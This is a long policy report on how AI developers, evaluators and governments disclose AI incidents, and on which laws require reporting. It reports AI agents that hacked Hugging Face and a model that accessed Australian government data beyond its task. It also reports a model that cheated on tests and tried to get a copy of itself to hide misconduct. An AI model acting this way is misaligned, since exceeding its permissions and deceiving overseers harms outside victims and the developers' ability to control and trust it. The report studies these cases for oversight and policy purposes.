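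Developers cannot rely on victims to detect incidents. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, caught a large and sustained attack within days. But Services Australia noticed nothing for 83 days, until OpenAI contacted it. The Philadelphia police received the false tip but may have had no way to tell that a model wrote it.

In August OpenAI set a goal of alerting its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to The Star's *OpenAI makes AI safety changes in wake of Hugging Face breach* (2026). If such a system had been working in June, it would have removed nearly all of the 54 days before discovery in the Australian case. It would not have shortened the 29 days that followed, or the 12 days Services Australia then took to contact OpenAI. An alert's usefulness also depends on the judgement of whoever receives it, and on 27 June the on-call team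 let the test continue.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the activity, when Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which did not know about the incident. The reporting inequality would predict this difference, since silence could no longer have kept the Hugging Face attack secret. But the Australian case also emerged from a far larger review of old records, which would have slowed even a company eager to report.

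In Australia, routing the report accounted for the shortest part of the delay but drew much of the criticism. OpenAI's choice of address was understandable, because organisations set up such inboxes for outsiders to report security flaws. But its email announced a "security vulnerability" and also explained that a model had already used it. Services Australia put the message through its ordinary checks for a reported flaw and confirmed the weakness before alerting the Signals Directorate. Like OpenAI, its staff wanted to be sure before they passed on bad news. In the Hugging Face case, a single exchange between the two companies on 20 July established what had happened.

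Telling the public is a separate decision, and the developer does not always control it. In the released messages, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In other cases, as with Gemini, journalists forced disclosure. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI also discussed what it called the "wiki incident", another case of unintended behaviour by its AI, only after Reuters had written about it. The company said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

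### The incidents that are missing

The table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. It omits incidents that no one has found and those that a company found but kept to itself, so it cannot be used to estimate how often developers stay silent. The average delay in the table is also likely to be too short, because an incident from the autumn of 2026 with a six-month delay will not become public until 2027.

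This second bias can be large. Suppose that ten incidents happen at the start of every month, and that companies disclose five of them after one month and the other five after six. After six months, an observer will have heard of all 30 incidents with the short delay but only five of the 30 with the long one. The observer will calculate an average delay of 1.7 months, when the true average is 3.5, and will conclude that companies disclose 86% of incidents within a month, when the true share is half.

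One of these discoveries also led to another. OpenAI found the Australian access because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its old records. If Hugging Face had been less alert, or the agents had picked a quieter target, OpenAI might have searched later or not at all. Other developers may hold similar records that they have had no reason to search.

For the same reason, the number of incidents a company has disclosed is a poor measure of how safe it is. Most rows in the table involve OpenAI or Anthropic models. Their models may misbehave more often, or the two companies may look harder for incidents and publish more of them, as South Africa did when it reported Omicron. A developer that has disclosed nothing might have had no incidents, or it might never have checked for them.

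## Why developers, evaluators and government testers hold back

According to one argument in economics, a company cannot hide bad news by staying silent, because outsiders will assume the worst. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it.

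Suppose quality runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would speak up. Buyers would then assume that a silent seller was at about 0.25, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would speak up too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking. Laxminarayan and Malani's four countries accept inspections one after another for the same reason.

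### Why silence does not give a company away

The argument assumes outsiders are sure that the seller knows the answer. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about managers and their shareholders. A company can prove what it has found but not that it has found nothing, so when it withholds bad news, outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that has no news.

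Let k be the chance that a company has any news, and let the news be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The company discloses its news only if it is better than t, the value outsiders assume when they hear nothing. Two groups stay silent. Companies without news make up 1 − k of the total and average 0.5. Companies hiding news make up k × t and average t/2. Outsiders assume the average of the two groups:

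t = [(1 − k) × 0.5 + k × t × t/2] / [(1 − k) + k × t]

The solution is t = √(1 − k) / (1 + √(1 − k)).

| Chance of having news (k) | Hides news below (t) | Has no news | Hides its news | Discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Laws that require logs and monitoring therefore reduce silence by making ignorance less believable. As k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of companies that say nothing falls from 71% to 32%. But this works only if outsiders know about the monitoring. If a developer raised its own k to 0.9 while everyone still assumed 0.5, it would continue to hide everything below 0.41, and so would be hiding something 37% of the time.

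Better monitoring also gives companies more to hide. The share of companies hiding news rises until k reaches 0.75 and then falls, so it is about the same at 0.9 as at 0.5. Companies disclose the worst news last, and serious AI incidents are among the worst news. Logs that only the developer can read will therefore lead it to disclose minor incidents sooner than serious ones.

OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes, so a claim that it didn't know about an incident would be less believable, and another gap like the 54 days in the Australian case would be much harder to explain.

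### What developers lose by disclosing

In Dye's model, a company that discloses information risks only outsiders' good opinion. AI developers have more to lose, including in court. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers suing over a data breach an outside security firm's report on the breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. A developer that records what its staff knew, and when, takes a similar risk. OpenAI's admission that its on-call team let the hacking test continue after an alert is the kind of fact a plaintiff looks for. This explanation for AI developers' silence is an inference from how companies behave after data breaches.

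Trade secrets are another concern, because a useful incident report may reveal how the developer trained the model and what its monitoring can detect. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that methods for making a model behave as intended are both a safeguard and part of the model's capabilities, so information about safety is hard to separate from information about capabilities. They propose that developers share commercially sensitive training details only with governments. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in protecting trade secrets, but evaluators also accept the concern.

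Companies can also limit the damage to their reputation by disclosing only part of what happened. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October and published a report the next day that did not name the systems affected. Hoefer notes that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public later that month. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to avoid bad headlines, but it also has a reason to be candid, since American investors can sue if the filing leaves out important facts. Anthropic has not said whether either reason affected what it published.

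Anthropic's report immediately drew the government's attention. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told all developers that they must report incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It announced no penalties, so Anthropic suffered little direct harm, but its rivals now had to report incidents too.

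In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it was too dangerous to release publicly. The Commerce Department later imposed an export control ban that forced Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable, its public version, according to the broadcaster KQ2. Officials were concerned that users could get around the models' guardrails, which is a separate issue from the danger Anthropic had disclosed. Even so, other developers may have concluded that disclosing a model's dangers invites a ban.

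Silence might not have protected Anthropic, however. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A developer deciding whether to stay silent has to consider what its business partners know as well as what its victims can detect.

Around the time of the ban, the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. So a worrying test result shortly before a launch can cost a developer weeks of sales while its rivals keep selling. Developers therefore have most reason to postpone a test or report before release, when the public would gain most from hearing about a danger. This incentive is an inference, since none of these accounts shows a developer delaying a report to protect a launch date.

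### Private evaluators and the terms they accept

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator can test a closed model once it is on sale, but needs the developer's permission to see unreleased versions, unedited reasoning or records of internal incidents.

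Developers can restrict what outside evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

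METR still published bad news under these terms. It reported that it had caught the model cheating on tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. It also reported that OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. Readers cannot check whether OpenAI would have let METR publish something worse.

METR had obtained better terms for a pilot study covering February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the AI agents they use internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

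The pilot's terms also let any company leave without METR disclosing it, as long as the company had not yet approved non-public information for the report. This creates the problem Dye described, because readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the list refused, was never asked or left partway through.

METR acknowledged that because it depends on good relations with the companies, it challenged relatively few removals and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR lists this practice among the limits of its independence, though a careful evaluator might drop such claims anyway.

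In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes. OpenAI also defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Those alerts bear most directly on how OpenAI's staff responded.

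Even so, the investigators found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face. People had previously believed the number was one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. A few days of restricted access greatly changed what the public knew about the scale of the attack. But on the day of publication, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

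Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers for income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Irregular, a security company, sells testing and auditing to frontier developers, as its staff disclose in a paper they co-wrote, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Such a company presumably risks losing a customer when it publishes an embarrassing result, though the paper gives no example.

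An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments. The fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one client, but each developer would still control access.

Evaluators can have their own incidents to report. On 31 August METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers share secrets only with evaluators they trust to keep them, so an evaluator has a strong reason not to disclose a breach.

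### Government testers

Governments have good reason to keep dangerous details of their test results secret. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods. It would withhold details such as test data on weapons and cyberattacks and ways of getting past safeguards.

Classification can restrict sharing much further. The main US testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and known until autumn 2026 as CAISI. According to CNN, some officials wanted to move its testing to the NSA, while others objected that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Those rules might stop testers from warning even the companies at risk, because few of the companies' staff have security clearances.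 This is a guess about a proposal, but American intelligence agencies withheld warnings from one another under similar rules before 2001.

CAISSI also depends on developers for access, because it tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May CAISSI had such agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Since these developers can shut it out, CAISSI has a reason to be tactful. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it is less quiet about what it finds. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISSI. The British institute has far more money and staff, which may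 explain some of the difference.

Political control explains more of the American silence. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order.

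The government has disclosed equally little about its rules for testing. It completed a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

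In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

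Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They also feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

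No published evidence shows that the White House has changed a CAISSI finding. But the centre had already stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders would probably not notice a change. Reporting directly to the president's staff might well get a warning acted on faster, but the public, and developers not included in those discussions, would still depend on the staff to pass it on.

### Reasons to disclose, and the record of 2026

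Developers sometimes disclose incidents, partly because a victim or a newspaper may publish first. The Hugging Face and Gemini cases fit this explanation. But this pressure is weak where victims notice nothing, as in Australia, and it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic reported visa applications that the State Department had never processed.

A wish to keep customers' trust might better explain Anthropic's candour. Customers who learn that a supplier hid an incident may doubt everything else it tells them, and Amazon's approach to Bessent suggests that business partners pay attention to safety. This does not show that customers reward a developer for disclosing an incident nobody else knew about. The companies' accounts also do not separate this motive from fear of discovery.

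Developers also share an interest in keeping the public and governments willing to let the industry operate. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank priorities for AI security, and they ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but did not say how the government would check on them.

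A shared interest is a weak motive for any single company, though. Suppose, in an invented example, that disclosing an incident does 10 units of harm to a developer and creates 20 units of goodwill, spread equally over five developers, including the one that disclosed. The industry gains 10 overall, but the developer that disclosed loses 6. Kolt and colleagues propose giving developers safety information from others only if they contribute their own, which would return some of the benefit to those who share. The industry also bore some of the burden of Anthropic's October report, because the White House's demand applied to everyone.

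Employees may also disclose safety information that their employer withholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting those who do. In 2026 such disclosures revealed more about the government than about developers. Unnamed officials told journalists about the June order to stop publishing, the planned move to the White House and the informal reporting. But the public learned of the warning signs that OpenAI staff had noticed since late May only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Employees may have tipped off the newspapers that later questioned Google and OpenAI, but none has said so publicly.

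## Which AI incidents the law requires developers to report

Much of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from victims, journalists and voluntary disclosures by developers, because the law required little disclosure. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general rule in the United States requires a developer to reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

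Some laws written for other purposes cover particular AI incidents. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Neither rule applies when a model gets into a government website but, as far as anyone can tell, does not access anyone's medical records.

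Three states have passed laws specifically about AI incidents, and the European Union has a broader one. They differ most in their reporting thresholds.

### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its duty to report falls on any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

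1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

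A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

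This is a high threshold. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until somebody was hurt.

New York nearly adopted a lower threshold for reporting. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model acting without a user's request, the escape of model weights and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's wording, including its definition of an incident. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York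 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts enough for a reasonable belief |
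| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

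The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. The information about the Illinois fines comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California's enacted law gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that takes months to find one has not missed the deadline. An analysis for the California Assembly described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. New York and Illinois leave less room for delay. Their deadlines start once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot postpone them by declining to reach a conclusion.

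In all three states, only the attorney general can seek fines for failing to report, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report but don't face these fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and far less for the largest developers. In the reporting inequality, the laws have raised P, the penalty for hiding an incident, from zero to a small number.

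The reports stay confidential. The states exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

None of the laws expressly requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. California's officials may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention affected companies or foreign governments. Even if the Medicare access had been reportable in California, Services Australia might not have heard about it from the state.

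### Why the 2026 incidents fell below the threshold

California officials found that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the definition, and the definition's wording makes the reason fairly clear. Nobody died or was physically injured, which rules out the first and third items. The known losses were in the millions of dollars, far below $1 billion, which rules out the second.

Only the deception clause is open to argument. OpenAI's agents used the internet without permission and left messages for one another, but acting without permission is not the same as deceiving the developer. If they did deceive OpenAI, lawyers could still dispute whether a test of hacking skills was "designed to elicit" the behaviour. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe, so the attack might count as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the developer makes that judgement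 first, and has little reason to reach a conclusion that would require it to report.

The incidents that OpenAI described to METR, in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, are closer to what the clause describes. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report them only if they showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe.

The Medicare case is simpler, because the access hurt nobody and no published account describes the model deceiving OpenAI. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition.

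If the incidents had been reportable, the legal deadlines would have required earlier notice only in the Australian case. OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face attack within two days of finding the activity, faster than any of the three laws requires. In the Australian case, it had written up the incident by 12 August but gave notice on 10 September. Counting from the write-up, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August, 14 days before OpenAI gave notice, and the 72-hour deadline on 15 August, 26 days before. The report would have gone to a government other than Australia's.

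### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. Article 55 covers the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

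The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, because the Act sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The Act also lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

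"Without undue delay" is vague, but the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers can therefore report an incident before they can fully explain it, which OpenAI failed to do in Australia.

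The Act's list of harms does not include the code's category of "serious cybersecurity breach", and much of the dispute over the Hugging Face attack comes from this gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. On this view, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office voluntarily.

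Another objection is that the Act excludes research and testing of a model before its release, except testing in real-world conditions, and the attack began in an internal test. A similar objection applies to the Australian case, because OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model involved.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) take the other side in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluding that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The Act supports their conclusion because it counts indirect harm, and property could include a company's servers and data. OpenAI had also signed a code that treats cyberattacks as reportable. If any of the models involved was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for testing before release would not protect OpenAI. An exclusion meant for experiments inside a laboratory also fits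 poorly when the models being tested have broken into another company's systems.

The Act's purpose supports the argument for a duty to report better than its list of harms does. A regulator could reasonably want to know about an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of other organisations' models. But a court deciding on a fine would start from the list, and it is doubtful that a break-in the company contained within days counts as "serious harm to property". The argument for having to report the Medicare access is even weaker, since Australia's deputy prime minister played down the harm.

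Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew of a security incident known as "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official incident report from the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

### The AI Office's inquiry

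The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and soon used them. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

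The AI Office had already read what the two companies chose to disclose and judged it insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. These subjects go well beyond one incident and relate to weaknesses evident in OpenAI's own account, such as the on-call team's decision to let a test continue after an alert.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The AI Office may not need to settle that question before asking about an incident, because it can request any information it needs to check whether a developer is meeting its other duties, including those to assess risks and keep its models secure. The Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer that leaves out something important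 risks a fine even if it could have argued that it had no duty to report the incident.

At the end of November, Fischer and Presta described the inquiry as an investigation and reported no finding or fine. The inquiry so far shows that the AI Office is willing to question a voluntary account, but it is still unclear whether the office can compel a better one.

### What Washington has asked for

The US government has relied mainly on pledges and demands. In September, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta say commits them to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

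The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, took a sterner tone in October when it demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But a task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, because that takes an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make it. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

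Developers still have reason to take the demand seriously. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so they know that the administration can hurt them in other ways. A developer may be free to ignore the demand, but a long-standing criminal law forbids knowingly false statements to federal agencies, even voluntary ones.

At the same meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, partly on "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The Force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Michael's process could at least establish whom a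 developer should call, which would have saved time in Australia.

The most careful federal definition so far is in voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October. Hoefer explains that they define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent did not cross the limits by itself.

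The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They ask developers to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. Developers can share what they learn with all three agencies. The practices cover the kinds of events that the state laws omit, but they are voluntary.

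### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make some of this compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

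The bill uses the same term as the states but defines it much more broadly. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. A model that escapes from a test environment has arguably escaped its developer's control, so the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. The Medicare case is less certain, because OpenAI had sent that model to look for data on the internet and it then exceeded its task.

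| Rule | Hugging Face attack | Medicare access |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Below the threshold; the deception clause is arguable | Below the threshold |
| EU AI Act, list of harms | Disputed | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable |
| Federal voluntary practices | Control incident | Probably a control incident |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Probably, as a loss of control | Arguable |

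The FRONTIER Act would also replace the three state laws' rules on incident reporting. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate, urging it not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The Act is stronger than the state laws on the reporting threshold. It is weaker in other ways, because it gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents, and it omits California's whistleblower protections.

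All three state laws already let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an officially designated federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Congress could therefore set a stricter standard without displacing the state laws.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

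### How grave an incident should be

Almost every disagreement about these laws is ultimately about the reporting threshold. Authorities miss warnings when the threshold is high, but a low one may bring in so many reports that they miss the warnings anyway.

Supporters of a high threshold can point to Reagan National Airport, where the FAA failed to pick out pilots' warnings about helicopters from thousands of other reports. AI models misbehave constantly during testing, partly because tests are meant to elicit misbehaviour. OpenAI searched billions of runs to find the Australian access. A state emergency office with a few specialists could investigate five grave reports properly, but it could not read a thousandth of those runs. A broad reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems or talking frankly to one another, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

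Penalties can make over-reporting worse. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that must report suspected money laundering and face a fine for each case they miss. If the fine is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they hardly suspect (defensive filing), and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. A larger fine may therefore end under-reporting but produce too many uninformative reports, especially when the threshold for reporting is vague.

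By this reasoning, defensive filing is more likely in Europe, where the fine is large and the definition of a reportable incident is uncertain, than in the American states, where the fine is small and almost no incident reaches the reporting threshold.

One argument for a low threshold is that a report adds most when the victim has noticed nothing. If an AI system killed more than 50 people or did $1 billion of damage, the authorities would usually learn of it from the news, so much of the states' definition requires reports where they add least. Catastrophes are also too rare to learn from, and regulators want warnings that help them prevent the first one.

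Reports seem less likely to overwhelm the authorities in AI than in banking because so few companies would file them. If six frontier developers each filed a report every day, the authorities would receive about 2,200 a year. NASA receives four times as many aviation reports in a month. AI reports would take longer to understand, but the companies required to file them could afford to pay for the analysts, and New York will charge large developers for its office's expenses.

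Whether more reports help depends on how well the recipient can sort them. Suppose that 1,000 events happen in a year, that ten of them are real warnings, and that an office can investigate 100. With a high reporting threshold, the office receives 20 reports, including three of the ten warnings, and investigates them all. With a low threshold, it receives all 1,000. If it chooses 100 at random, it finds one warning on average, fewer than with the high threshold. If it skims all the reports first and chooses 100 that include six of the warnings, it finds twice as many as with the high threshold. In this example, the low threshold is better as long as the office picks out more than three of the ten warnings when it skims.

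A law can also avoid some of the trade-off by basing the threshold on what the model did instead of how much damage followed. Staff can often tell within hours that a model has entered someone else's computer system without permission, but they may need weeks to establish the damage. A duty to report such intrusions would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and would have excluded the many tests in which a model misbehaved without affecting anyone outside the developer. It would not cover dangerous-capability findings or internal near misses, but developers could summarise those at longer intervals. The state laws require something similar, since large developers must normally send officials a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

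### Cruise and the price of an incomplete report

A duty to report achieves little if a company can meet it while leaving out the worst part of an incident. The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), dealt with such a case after a crash in San Francisco. Since 2021 it had required companies that run self-driving cars to report serious crashes within a day, update those reports after ten days, and report less serious crashes monthly.

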